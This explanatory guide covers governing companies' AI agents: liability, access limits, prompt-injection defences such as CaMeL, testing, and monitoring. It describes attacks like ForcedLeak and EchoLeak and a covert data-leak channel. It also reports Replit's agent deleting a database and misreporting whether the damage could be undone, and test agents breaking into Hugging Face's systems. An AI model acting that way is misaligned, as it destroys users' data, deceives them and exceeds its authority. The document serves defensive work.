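### Deciding what an agent may do

The agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but they don't say how to turn the result into a decision. One way to do it is this:

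1. Ask whether ordinary software could do the task, or whether the company could drop it. The guidance suggests considering both for repetitive work.
2. Name an owner and someone who can stop the agent at any hour it runs. If nobody will take these roles, refuse the agent.
3. For autonomy, list every action the agent can take and mark those that take effect before a person has seen them.
4. For access, note the data and systems that each action touches, and whether outsiders can write any of the text the agent reads. If they can, assume that an attacker may choose the action.
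5. For reversibility, ask whether the company can undo the action itself, how long that takes, and what might happen in the meantime. Try it once. Replit's agent gave its user false information about whether he could undo the damage.
6. Decide action by action. Let the agent act alone if the worst outcome is small and the company can undo it. Require a person's approval if the outcome could be serious or permanent. Remove the tool if nobody could check the action properly, or if checking would take as long as doing the work. If what remains isn't worth having, refuse the agent.

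The owner or the system's designer should decide when an agent needs approval. The guidance warns against leaving that decision to the agent. An injected instruction could lead the agent to treat approval as unnecessary.

Suppose the manufacturing company has three proposals to consider.

| Agent | Autonomy | Access | Reversibility | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts machine operators' fault reports into repair queues | Acts alone | Internal reports only | Anyone can move a report back | Approve |
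| Invoice agent | Would pay alone | Outsiders' emails, ledger, bank account | A bank payment may be impossible to recover | Approve, but a person releases each payment |
| Updates suppliers' bank details from their emails | Would act alone | Outsiders' emails, the payment records | The ledger entry is easy to restore, but payments based on it are not | Refuse |

The fault-sorting agent is close to what the agencies seem to have in mind. Its worst likely error is putting a dangerous fault in a slow queue, so operators should keep reporting dangerous faults by telephone. An employee could still write a misleading report, but could achieve little by it because the agent's only tool moves reports between queues.

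The invoice agent can read emails, match them with orders and prepare payments on its own. The person releasing a payment needs to see the original invoice and the ledger entry, because the agent's summary could repeat an attacker's false claims. After some months of good results, the company might let the agent pay small invoices from established suppliers by itself. It should then repeat the procedure, because a person would no longer release those payments.

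*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems in which one organisation controls every agent, systems in which several organisations share rules, and open environments with no common authority. The manufacturing company may have only one agent in this process, but its suppliers might use agents to write and chase invoices. Two agents could then negotiate a price by email without anyone reading the emails. The company can't retrain or stop a supplier's agent, so it should decide in advance what its own agent may agree to.

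The bank-details agent could enable fraud, even though a clerk can correct a ledger entry in seconds. The invoice agent checks each invoice against the ledger, so an attacker who got a false account number into the ledger could then send an invoice that passed every check, including a quick look by the person releasing the payment. A proper safeguard would be to telephone the supplier on a known number, after which typing in the new account takes another minute. With only forty suppliers, such changes are rare, so the agent would save almost no time.

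This example also shows why adding up scores for autonomy, access and reversibility would be unwise, since two low-risk scores could offset a high-risk one that should decide the matter. Many companies already separate actions by risk. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 53% said their agents handled low-risk tasks alone while people reviewed riskier actions, and only 13% reported fully autonomous agents.

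### Who answers for the harm

If the invoice agent pays a criminal, the company will generally still owe the real supplier. The company can't expect to avoid liability by blaming the agent, which is not a legal person and has no money.

The best-known decision on this point is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares. The chatbot answered that a passenger could book at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, but Air Canada refused the reduction because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

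Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information its chatbot gave. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

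Some accounts make too much of the case. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* attributes to Air Canada the argument that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", but the phrase is Rivers's summary of what the airline's position amounted to. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) treats the ruling as establishing that companies are liable for what their AI systems say on their behalf. But Rivers found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so a company with good records of testing and correction might do better. The tribunal handles small claims, its decisions don't bind other courts, and Air Canada didn't produce the contract terms it relied on. The ruling also concerned a chatbot that only gave information, not an agent that can move money.

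American law on AI agents remains unsettled. According to Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II*, courts may apply the rules for people who act on someone else's behalf. A company's settings and permissions, or its habit of letting the agent do similar things, could be evidence that it authorised an action. If the invoice agent emails a supplier to accept a higher price, the supplier could argue that it reasonably believed the agent had authority to agree. A company that knowingly keeps the benefit of an unauthorised deal may also be treated as having approved it. The register and approval records could therefore be used as evidence in court, which is another reason to keep them accurate.

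Vendors may be liable too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US court let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, which supplied employers with software for screening job applicants. The ruling did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the EU AI Act's duties for deployers, which apply only to AI systems the Act classes as high-risk. Deployers must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. Employers must also tell affected workers before using such a system at work.

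These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A system already in use before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their systems don't change. It isn't obvious whether a vendor's new model version would count as a significant change.

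The recruiter's CV-scoring system would probably be high-risk, but the invoice agent probably isn't, because paying suppliers is not an Annex III use. Other duties already apply more widely. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), providers and deployers of certain systems have had to meet the Act's transparency rules since 2 August 2026, including rules on informing users. A company that builds its own agent may count as its provider. Deployers must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The original duty, which was to ensure that understanding, was stricter.

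In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced an AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that it could make both the builders of agents and the businesses that run them civilly and criminally liable when the agents hack something. It is still only a bill, and it may not cover an agent that pays the wrong account. Financial firms face more immediate pressure because FINRA, which oversees American brokers, has told them to develop procedures for agents that may act beyond the scope the user intended, according to PYMNTS.

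Dickinson Wright also reports that one of the biggest AI providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a term may decide whether the manufacturing company can recover its loss from the vendor. It doesn't affect the supplier, which never agreed to the vendor's terms and can still ask the manufacturing company for the $4,200 it is owed.

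## Limiting what an agent can reach and do

The manufacturing company will probably have to answer for its invoice agent's payments, so it needs limits that work even when the model is wrong. It should assume that an attacker will sometimes mislead the model, and that the model will sometimes make mistakes on its own. Writing "never pay an unknown account" into the standing instructions makes a wrong payment less likely. But *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that a prompt cannot enforce anything. If the model requests the payment anyway, only ordinary code between the model and the bank can stop it.

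Checking an agent's proposed action is easier than detecting attacks, according to an article published by O'Reilly. A filter for malicious instructions has to handle anything an attacker might write, while a check on a proposed payment only has to determine whether the company permits it, regardless of why the model proposed it. A payment of $42,000 exceeds a $5,000 limit whether the cause was an attacker, a misread decimal point or a bug in the ledger connector.

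### Which combinations are dangerous

Three rules of thumb help a company to see which agents need the strictest limits.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally that an attacker could use to steal the data. Copilot had all three when EchoLeak worked against it. The rule is easy to apply because a buyer needs only a list of the agent's tools and content sources. But it addresses only data theft, and an agent that reads strangers' emails and can delete ledger entries could do a lot of damage without having the trifecta, even if it can't send anything.

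Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and covers more kinds of harm. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have at most two of these properties in a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

A new session starts with none of the earlier text in the model's context. Meta says an agent that needs all three properties in one session shouldn't run autonomously and needs a person's approval or another reliable check.

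The invoice agent has all three. The company can't remove A because the agent's job is to read suppliers' emails, and it can't remove B because the agent needs it to match invoices to orders. It can restrict C, and already does so by having a person release each payment.

Meta lists several things its rule doesn't cover, including agents' own mistakes and excessive privileges. Replit's agent needed only B and C to delete a live database. The rule's focus on sessions leaves another gap. Suppose one agent copies a false account number from an email into the ledger on Monday, and on Tuesday another agent reads the ledger and pays that account. If the company counts its own ledger as trustworthy, the second agent has only B and C. Starting the second agent with an empty context doesn't help, because the false account number is already in the ledger.

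The NCSC has a stricter rule, which Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* paraphrases as saying that a model can't have more privileges than the parties interacting with it. When the invoice agent opens a supplier's email, its privileges should therefore fall to the supplier's. The agent should still be able to submit an invoice or ask when it will be paid, but it shouldn't be able to order a payment or look at a competitor's prices, because the supplier isn't allowed to do either.

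This is probably the most useful of the three rules because it gives an answer for each tool and covers payments as well as data. However, it can be hard to know who wrote the text, since a colleague may forward a stranger's message or a clerk may have typed a ledger entry from an email. If several people contributed, the safe choice is to give the agent only the privileges they all share, which may be none. The rule also gives an attacker who has taken over the finance director's mailbox all of the director's privileges. Like the other rules, it doesn't help when the model misreads a genuine order.

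### Identity, credentials and sandboxes

Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took actions nobody had authorised. Formal guidance will eventually replace it. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, writes that the interim advice is mainly for organisations building environments where agents will have a lot of autonomy. A firm that buys a finished product can't apply all of the advice but can ask its vendor about each point.

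The NCSC wants each agent to have its own identity, separate from those of people and other systems. If the invoice agent logged in as the head of accounts, it could do everything she can. The bank's records wouldn't show which of them had made a payment, and the company couldn't disable the agent's login without locking her out too.

The agent should also have only the permissions its task needs. The NCSC counts every credential available to an agent as part of its "blast radius", meaning the harm it could do if it malfunctioned or an attacker took control. These credentials include the keys that programs use to call other services, the permissions employees have granted to apps, and the agent's logged-in browser sessions, which people often forget.

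Credentials should expire as soon as the work allows. If the attackers behind the LiteLLM malware had stolen a key that expired after ten minutes, they would have had little time to use it. But a short lifetime doesn't prevent a misled agent from making a bad payment within those ten minutes. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential doesn't establish which specific actions are authorised.

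A company can also keep the credential away from the agent by using a proxy, a program that passes on requests. The agent sends its request without the credential, and the proxy checks the destination, adds the credential and forwards the request. An injected instruction can't make the model reveal the credential, because it never appears in the model's text. The instruction can still make the agent send a bad request that the proxy accepts.

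Delegation between agents needs a further rule. Suppose a clerk who may read orders but not change them asks an agent that may do both. If the ledger checks only the agent's rights, the clerk can change orders through it, which makes the agent a confused deputy. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes calculating the rights of the whole chain:

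effective rights = R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ

Each R is the set of unexpired rights that one person or agent in the chain holds, and ∩ keeps only the rights common to all the sets, which here is the right to read orders. Adding another agent to the chain can shrink the result but never enlarge it.

The NCSC says that agents should always run in a sandbox. Where possible, the network should refuse every connection except those on an allowlist. The invoice agent needs to reach only the mail system, the ledger, the bank and the vendor's model. The NCSC's scale for network restrictions has four levels, from unrestricted access at the bottom to no external access and a locally hosted model at the top. An agent that uses a commercial model over the internet can't reach the top level. A similar scale for computing runs from sharing a machine with other work to dedicated hardware. The invoice agent needs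 neither extreme, but a company that lets an agent hunt for security flaws should aim for the top level of both scales.

An allowlist needs maintenance. O'Reilly describes ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce platform that the security firm Noma disclosed in September 2025. An outsider could put instructions into a web form for sales enquiries. When an employee later asked the agent to process the enquiry, the agent sent customer data to a domain on Salesforce's list of trusted sites. The domain's registration had expired, and Noma's researchers had bought it for about five dollars.

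The NCSC also warns that an agent might find and exploit a weakness in the sandbox, so it recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks of their configuration. Even a perfect sandbox would let the invoice agent contact the bank, so the company still needs to control the instructions the agent sends to the bank.

### Fixed checks on tool calls

A check on tool calls is a small program that receives each request from the model before it is carried out. O'Reilly's example is a procurement agent that may approve invoices only from registered vendors and only up to $50,000, and must get a person's approval above $10,000. If the model tries to approve a $1.2 million invoice, the program discards the request and notifies a person instead of calling the payment system.

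The model has to submit its request as separate fields, such as a supplier and an amount. If it could write "please settle the Acme invoice" instead, the company would need another language model to interpret the sentence, and an attacker could fool that model too. Sometimes the original input is just as vague, as when a supplier emails "wire us our balance". A model can then propose an amount, but the program should check it against the company's own records rather than the email.

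*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that such checks can help agents finish their tasks, although companies often assume that they make an agent safer but less useful. The paper's checks are short Python conditions on a tool's inputs and the state of the database. They raised success on a benchmark by stopping the agent from quietly corrupting records in ways that made the task impossible to complete. The benchmark's own tools allowed actions that broke its policies, so the gain would probably be smaller with a ledger that already rejects invalid entries.

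Fixed checks don't work for some judgements, such as whether an email is a scam. For these, O'Reilly recommends limiting the consequences of mistakes by making actions reversible and having people review the bigger ones.

### CaMeL

A check on payments stops a bad request after the model has made it. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, prevents outside text from adding requests. For example, if an engineer asks an assistant to send the drawing for an order to the address in a supplier's latest email, text in that email cannot add another request.

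1. A privileged model receives only the engineer's request. It writes a short program: find the supplier's latest email, extract the address, fetch the drawing, and send the drawing to the address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs the address, the interpreter gives the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools. This model returns the address as a value. The privileged model never reads the email or the value.
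4. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may receive it. The address came from an outsider, and the drawing is confidential.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with the company's policy. The policy might allow confidential drawings to go only to addresses in the supplier's record. The interpreter stops any other call or asks a person.

If the email also contains an instruction to forward the price list, nothing happens, because no line of the program forwards a price list. An attacker could still trick the quarantined model into returning the wrong address, which the tags are meant to catch.

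*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) models such designs mathematically and shows that the tags let a monitor detect and block replies that contain private data. Without the tags, an injection can make the quarantined model copy private notes into a reply, which the program then sends.

But tags that follow only the data can still let private information leak. Suppose the program asks the quarantined model a yes-or-no question about an outsider's message and some private notes, then sends the outsider one of two standard replies depending on the answer. Both replies are harmless, and neither carries a private tag. An injection in the message can make the answer "yes" exactly when the notes contain a particular fact, so the outsider can tell from the reply whether they do. A stricter interpreter could tag everything that depends on the answer, but it would also block many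 legitimate replies.

CaMeL's main drawback is its lack of flexibility. The privileged model has to write its program before anyone knows what the email contains, so the design suits tasks like "send this drawing" much better than "deal with whatever is in the mailbox". The original invoice agent might have responded to an unexpected price by searching for an agreed change. Under CaMeL, the program can do this only if the privileged model wrote that step into it in advance. Someone also has to write the policies, and if these are too strict, employees will face constant requests for approval.

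### Simpler designs

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs and classifies CaMeL as an example of "code-then-execute". All six follow the principle that untrusted text, once an agent has read it, must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
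|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results | A malicious user can ask for the wrong action on the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside content | Change the content of a planned call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
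| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads outside text without tools | Falsify the values it extracts |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the outside data | Falsify the values the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the removal |

In one example, an agent searches a folder for this month's invoices and emails the details to the accounts department. In a careless design, a malicious file could make the agent read other files and send them to an attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can still cause that model to count it as an invoice, but an attacker could achieve the same with a fake invoice.

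Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current models. This is a good reason for a company to build several narrow agents instead of one general one. But the researchers' design patterns mostly control which actions outside text can trigger, not whether the text is true. A false amount in a number field is still a valid number, so the company also needs fixed checks.

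### Rules for whole sequences of actions

Some harm comes from combinations of actions that are acceptable individually. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a database and then emails someone outside the company. It may need permission for both, and ordinary access control doesn't take into account what the agent did before. They propose a policy function that estimates the probability of a violation from four inputs:

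P(violation) = f(agent, actions so far, proposed action, state of the organisation)

A limit of ten payments a day is a simple example of such a rule. The tenth and eleventh payments may look identical, so the program can tell them apart only by counting the payments already made that day.

Several research systems from 2026 enforce more complicated rules. In *Sapien* (2026), the policy describes permitted sequences of tool calls. The system allows a new call only if it and the calls before it could begin a permitted sequence. It can also compare values between calls. For the invoice agent, a policy could require an order check before each payment, for the same order. Sapien also allows conditions in ordinary language, which a language-model classifier evaluates. These conditions are convenient, but an attacker might fool the classifier, so a company shouldn't rely on them for payments.

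*VIGIL* (2026) similarly checks the whole run rather than each request, using a logic solver to determine whether an action would break a rule. FORGE, the system described in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), tracks where information came from, even when it passes from one agent to another. This could help in the case where one agent writes a false account number in the ledger on Monday and another pays that account on Tuesday, provided the system records where the ledger entry came from.

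Most companies don't need a dedicated policy language yet. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) argues for reusing an existing monitoring tool, but notes that enough custom code can do the same for a limited history. A counter and a few conditions are enough for a company with one invoice agent. A bank with fifty agents that pass work to each other has a much better reason to use a general system.

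Evidence from production use is harder to find. Kaptein and colleagues present a framework without experimental results. Tallam found that the core of a policy engine makes decisions in millionths of a second, so speed shouldn't be an obstacle, but hasn't yet tested the full system with a live agent. A company that adopts one of these systems now should expect to do much of the testing itself.

### Redesigning the invoice agent

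The manufacturing company first had a person release every payment. After some good months, it wants to pay routine invoices automatically. This design lets it do so without giving a model access to the bank:

1. An ordinary program takes one new email from the mailbox and passes it to the reader, a language model with no tools and no access to the ledger or other emails.
2. The reader returns four fields: invoice number, order number, amount and bank account. The program rejects any value in the wrong format. There is no field for comments, because an attacker could use one to send a message to the next model or person.
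3. The program looks up the order in the ledger. The order must be open, the goods must have arrived, and the amount must be no more than the company still owes. The company must not have paid the same invoice before.
4. The program compares the bank account with the approved account in the ledger. If they match, it uses the ledger's copy for the payment.
5. The program checks that the payment is no more than $5,000 and that it has made fewer than ten automatic payments that day.
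6. If everything is in order, the program pays the invoice and sends a standard confirmation to the supplier's address in the ledger. Only this program has the bank credential.
7. A person in the accounts team decides on everything else.

The company should also set the same limits at the bank, if the bank offers this, so that a bug in the company's program can't remove them.

A $42,000 invoice for a $4,200 order now fails two checks and goes to a person. An email with hidden instructions can make the reader return false values, but the company pays only if those values match an open order and an approved account. At worst, an attacker who controls only the email can therefore get the company to pay a real supplier for a real order, perhaps on the wrong day.

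The program can pay at most 10 × $5,000 = $50,000 a day. Before the redesign, an agent making payments on its own could have emptied the account. $50,000 a day still adds up to $1 million over 20 working days, so someone needs to check the payments daily. The limit doesn't cover payments that people approve.

Most of the remaining types of fraud predate AI. A supplier may send goods of poor quality and bill for the full price. An employee who can create suppliers and orders may invent both, record a delivery, and keep each invoice under $5,000. A criminal may persuade a clerk to approve a false bank account for a real supplier. The company needs the usual safeguards against these, such as having different people create suppliers, record deliveries and approve bank accounts. It should be especially careful with the approved accounts because the program pays into them without further approval.

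The redesign also makes the system much less of an agent. The reader cannot choose actions and the rest is fixed code, so the system is a workflow under the definition that Reid and colleagues use. A person, rather than the model, now looks into any unexpected price. This seems a good trade-off for a company with forty suppliers. The company could also ask suppliers to enter invoices in a web form, which would remove the need for a language model, though some suppliers would probably keep sending emails.

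### When a person should approve

The NCSC distinguishes three arrangements for human oversight. A person "in the loop" approves an action before it happens, a person "on the loop" watches and can intervene, and an agent "out of the loop" runs without human review. Watching is enough for the agent that sorts fault reports, but someone watching would often be too late to stop a bank payment, which the company may never recover.

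Approval works only if the person checks what they are approving. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and Meta mentions users who confirm a warning blindly. Kaptein and colleagues add that reviewers given a lot of text and little time may approve actions without properly checking them. They also note that an attacker could lead an agent to the approval step through a series of harmless-looking actions, so the reviewer might see nothing wrong with the last one.

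These are arguments, not measurements of how often people approve agents' requests out of habit. But people learn to click past browser warnings, and there is no obvious reason why they would treat agents' requests differently. A company can test its own staff, for example by adding ten invoices with wrong account numbers over a few months, with the real payments blocked, and counting how many the staff catch. If they approve four of the ten, the company shouldn't treat approval as a strong safeguard.

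The number of approval requests also matters. With 400 invoices a month and 20 working days, the redesigned system can pay at most 200 automatically, so the accounts team has to decide on at least 200. At two minutes each, 200 invoices take under seven hours a month, compared with over 13 hours when a person released every payment. The company could also keep using the 13 hours and give each of the 200 four minutes. That would probably be wiser at first, because the invoices left to the team include all those that failed a check.

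Some vendors are reducing the number of approval requests by having a classifier review actions instead of a person. Willison reports that Anthropic has made this approach, called auto mode, the default in Claude Code for its Pro, Max and Team plans. This is reasonable for a coding agent that runs hundreds of harmless commands in a sandbox, if the alternative is a programmer who clicks "yes" every time. It would be a poor choice for bank payments, because an attacker may be able to fool the classifier as well as the agent.

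Human review is most useful for decisions that are rare, serious and hard to reverse, and that people can check independently. For the manufacturing company, these include the first payment to a new supplier, any payment above $5,000, any change to an approved bank account, and any request to give the agent more rights. There is little point in asking a person to confirm a $300 payment that has passed every check, or a decision they can judge only from the agent's own summary.

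The approval screen should show the original invoice, the order and the reason for the referral, such as "account differs from the one in the ledger". Approval should apply only to the account and amount shown, so that neither can change between approval and payment. The screen can't replace a phone call to the supplier about a new bank account, because the same criminal may have sent both the invoice and the request to change the account.

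## Testing, monitoring and stopping agents in use

The redesigned invoice system sends doubtful invoices to a person, but the company doesn't yet know how often the reader model gets an ordinary invoice wrong, or whether that will change when the vendor updates the model. To find out, the company has to test the system before release and after each change. It also has to notice when something goes wrong in use and be able to stop the system quickly.

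### Testing before release

The company should test a copy of the system, with a copy of the ledger and a fake bank. The copied system should hold no credentials that work outside the test, in case the test goes wrong.

Most of the test cases should be old invoices that the accounts team has already decided on, so the right answers are known. Others should be harder to process, such as a duplicate, a credit note, an invoice in euros or a photograph of a crumpled page. Some should contain hidden instructions. Testers should also cause failures on purpose, such as losing the bank's reply after it has made a payment. The program might then pay again, and improving the model would not prevent that.

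Testers should score each run by what the ledger and the fake bank contain at the end, because the agent's own report can be false, as Replit's customer discovered.

The fixed checks need a different kind of test. A program that rejects payments above $5,000 and allows only ten payments a day should apply those limits every time, so it is enough to test a few cases at the edges, such as $5,000.00, $5,000.01 and an eleventh payment on the same day. Testers should send these requests straight to the program, because the model might never produce the bad request the check is meant to stop.

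A model can give two different answers about the same invoice, so one correct answer proves little. The company needs to run each test many times and analyse the results statistically.

### What a clean test result means

Suppose the reader makes no mistakes in n tests. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is the solution of

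(1 − p)^n = 0.05

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For large n it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound | Wrong invoices at that rate, out of 400 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 38 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 12 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 4 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 1 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 1 every ten weeks |

If an agent passes 300 test cases without a failure, the result supports only the claim that its failure rate is below about 1%, though the true rate may be much lower. A single failure in 300 raises that bound to about 1.6%. If the company then rewrites the agent's instructions until the failed case passes, it needs new cases to measure the failure rate, because it has adjusted the agent to fit the original 300.

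The tests also have to be independent. Running 30 invoices ten times each gives a good idea of how the reader handles those 30, but it isn't 300 independent tests. And the bound applies only to invoices like those in the sample. If they were all tidy PDFs from established suppliers, the bound doesn't cover handwritten invoices.

Testing agents with hidden instructions is a good way to find weaknesses, but a clean result isn't an estimate of the company's risk. It is even less useful for predicting what attackers will do, because they adapt.

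### Retesting after a change

A test result applies to one combination of model, instructions, tools and permissions. The amount of retesting depends on which of them has changed.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Model version | Everything that involves the model |
| Standing instructions | Everything that involves the model, since a sentence added for one supplier may affect the others |
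| Tool or connector | Every case that uses it, including failures such as a lost reply, and all the model's cases if the model reads the tool's description |
| Permission or limit | The fixed checks, and the decision about what the agent may do alone |
| None that the company knows of | A small random sample every night |

The nightly sample is meant to catch updates that the vendor doesn't announce. In Help Net Security's *Bellini Capital CISO on AI security governance*, Brian Blakley warns that the model underneath a product can change while the product's version number stays the same. His team keeps a set of scenarios with validated results, reruns them, and looks for changes in recommended actions, data handling and use of permissions. The team also pins the model to an exact version where the vendor allows this.

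Blakley can't name a silent update that caused an incident at his company, though he says his team may have measured the wrong things. Nightly tests therefore guard against a plausible risk that has little record of causing harm. But they take little effort. The manufacturing company can draw 50 old invoices at random each night and compare the invoice reader's answers with the known ones.

If the reader normally gets 1% wrong, four or more errors in a night's sample would happen by chance less than once in 600 nights. If an update raised the error rate to 10%, the sample would contain at least four errors on about three nights out of four, so the company would probably find out the next morning. A rise from 1% to 2% would typically take about eight weeks to trigger the same alarm.

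When the company knows about an update in advance, it can run both versions on the same invoices and check each one where the answers differ. This is more informative than comparing failure rates alone. With 300 invoices, error rates of 1% and 3% would produce about three and nine errors, a difference that could still be due to luck. The new version can then process live invoices alongside the old one for a week, without the ability to make payments.

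### What to log

Someone investigating a wrong payment needs to work out what the model read, what it requested, and why the program agreed. For each invoice, the system should record:

- the email and attachments, and the exact text that went into the model
- the model's output
- each tool call with its inputs and result, including calls that a check refused and the reason for refusing them
- the identity the system used for the call, and the name of anyone who approved it
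- the versions of the model, instructions, tools and checks
- the time, and a reference number that links all of these.

Version numbers are easy to leave out of an agent's log, but without them the company can't tell whether twelve unusual payments all happened under the same model update. The company should store the log where the agent's own accounts can add records but not change or delete them.

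Storing logs costs very little for 400 invoices a month, but it can cost a lot for a company with hundreds of coding agents. An agent product sends the whole text so far to the model at every step, so a log that stores each input in full repeats the same material many times. If each of 40 steps adds one page, the full inputs total 1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820 pages, while the additions alone total 40. Storing only the additions is enough if the company can rebuild each input from them.

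Privacy is the more serious drawback. The log will contain suppliers' bank details, employees' names and decisions, and anything strangers put in an email. It may also contain passwords that someone pasted into a message. A thief who stole the log might not need to break into anything else. EU data protection law also forbids companies from keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires, and some countries restrict the monitoring of staff. A sensible compromise is to remove passwords before storage, let only a few people read the full text, and delete that text sooner than the records of tool calls and identities.

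### Detecting departures from normal work

Simple counts are the best place to start. The company can set alarms for the number of tool calls per invoice, the daily cost of the model, refused requests, and any activity when the system should be idle. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) cites a laboratory test in which agents ran in wasteful loops for nine days. A limit on cost or running time would have ended the loops on the first day.

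Counts can miss a change in the mix of an agent's work. Marín and Chaudhary propose comparing the recent mix with a reference period, separately for tool calls and for outcomes, using a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the recent share of outcome i and qᵢ is its share in the reference period. D is zero if the two mixes are identical, and it is larger the more they differ.

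Suppose the invoice system normally pays 50% of invoices, refers 45% to a person and rejects 5% because the reader's answer is in the wrong format. One week, out of 100 invoices, it pays 50, refers 30 and rejects 20. D is about 0.16, whereas chance alone would produce about 0.01 with that many invoices. Perhaps an update has changed how the reader writes amounts. An alarm on the number of payments would not have gone off, because that number hasn't changed.

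In a company with one agent, a clerk could notice the same thing from a bar chart. The formula is more useful with fifty agents and dozens of tools. It won't catch an attacker who gets one false invoice through, because one invoice hardly affects the mix. It also ignores the order of events, so the company needs a separate rule for patterns such as Marín and Chaudhary's example of five transfers of $4,800 in a row to the same destination. Their system for combining these methods has not yet been evaluated empirically.

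The rule in their design that automatic controls can tighten an agent's limits but never relax them is still worth copying. It means that an attacker who makes the agent's behaviour look normal for a month gains no extra freedom.

### Why most alarms are false

When harmful events are rare, a detector can be right about nearly every event and still produce mostly false alarms. If a company's agents make 100,000 tool calls a month, 10 of them harmful, a detector that correctly classifies 99% of both harmful and harmless calls will flag about 10 harmful calls and 1,000 harmless ones.

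- Of the 10 harmful calls, it flags about 10.
- Of the 99,990 harmless calls, it flags 1%, or about 1,000.

The security team gets about 1,010 alarms a month, and only about 1% are real. Checking each one for ten minutes takes 168 hours, roughly one person's full-time job. After a few hundred false alarms, that person may well start closing them without looking properly.

The detector already finds almost all the harmful calls, so catching a larger share of them wouldn't help. The company could instead reduce false alarms by checking fewer harmless calls. If nine of the ten harmful calls are among the 2,000 that move money or send data outside the company, a detector that checks only those 2,000 will produce about 20 false alarms and nine real ones, but it will miss the tenth harmful call.

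Even an alarm that is probably false can justify a pause. If an alarm about the invoice system has a 1% chance of being real, and the system can pay out $50,000 in a day, the expected loss from ignoring the alarm for a day is up to $500. Holding payments for an hour costs almost nothing. But if an agent runs a production line, stopping it for an hour could cost more than the expected loss from ignoring the alarm.

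### What Hugging Face saw

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where companies and researchers share AI models and datasets.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) says the company found the intrusion through a system that uses language models to separate security signals from daily noise. No single signal was decisive, and the system raised the alarm after connecting several. SANS, a security training organisation, explains that each of the agents' early probes fell below the threshold for escalation. Lowering the threshold for every probe would have caused the flood of false alarms described above, so combining weak signals was probably the better approach.

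The attack continued over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests its weekend response had been too slow.

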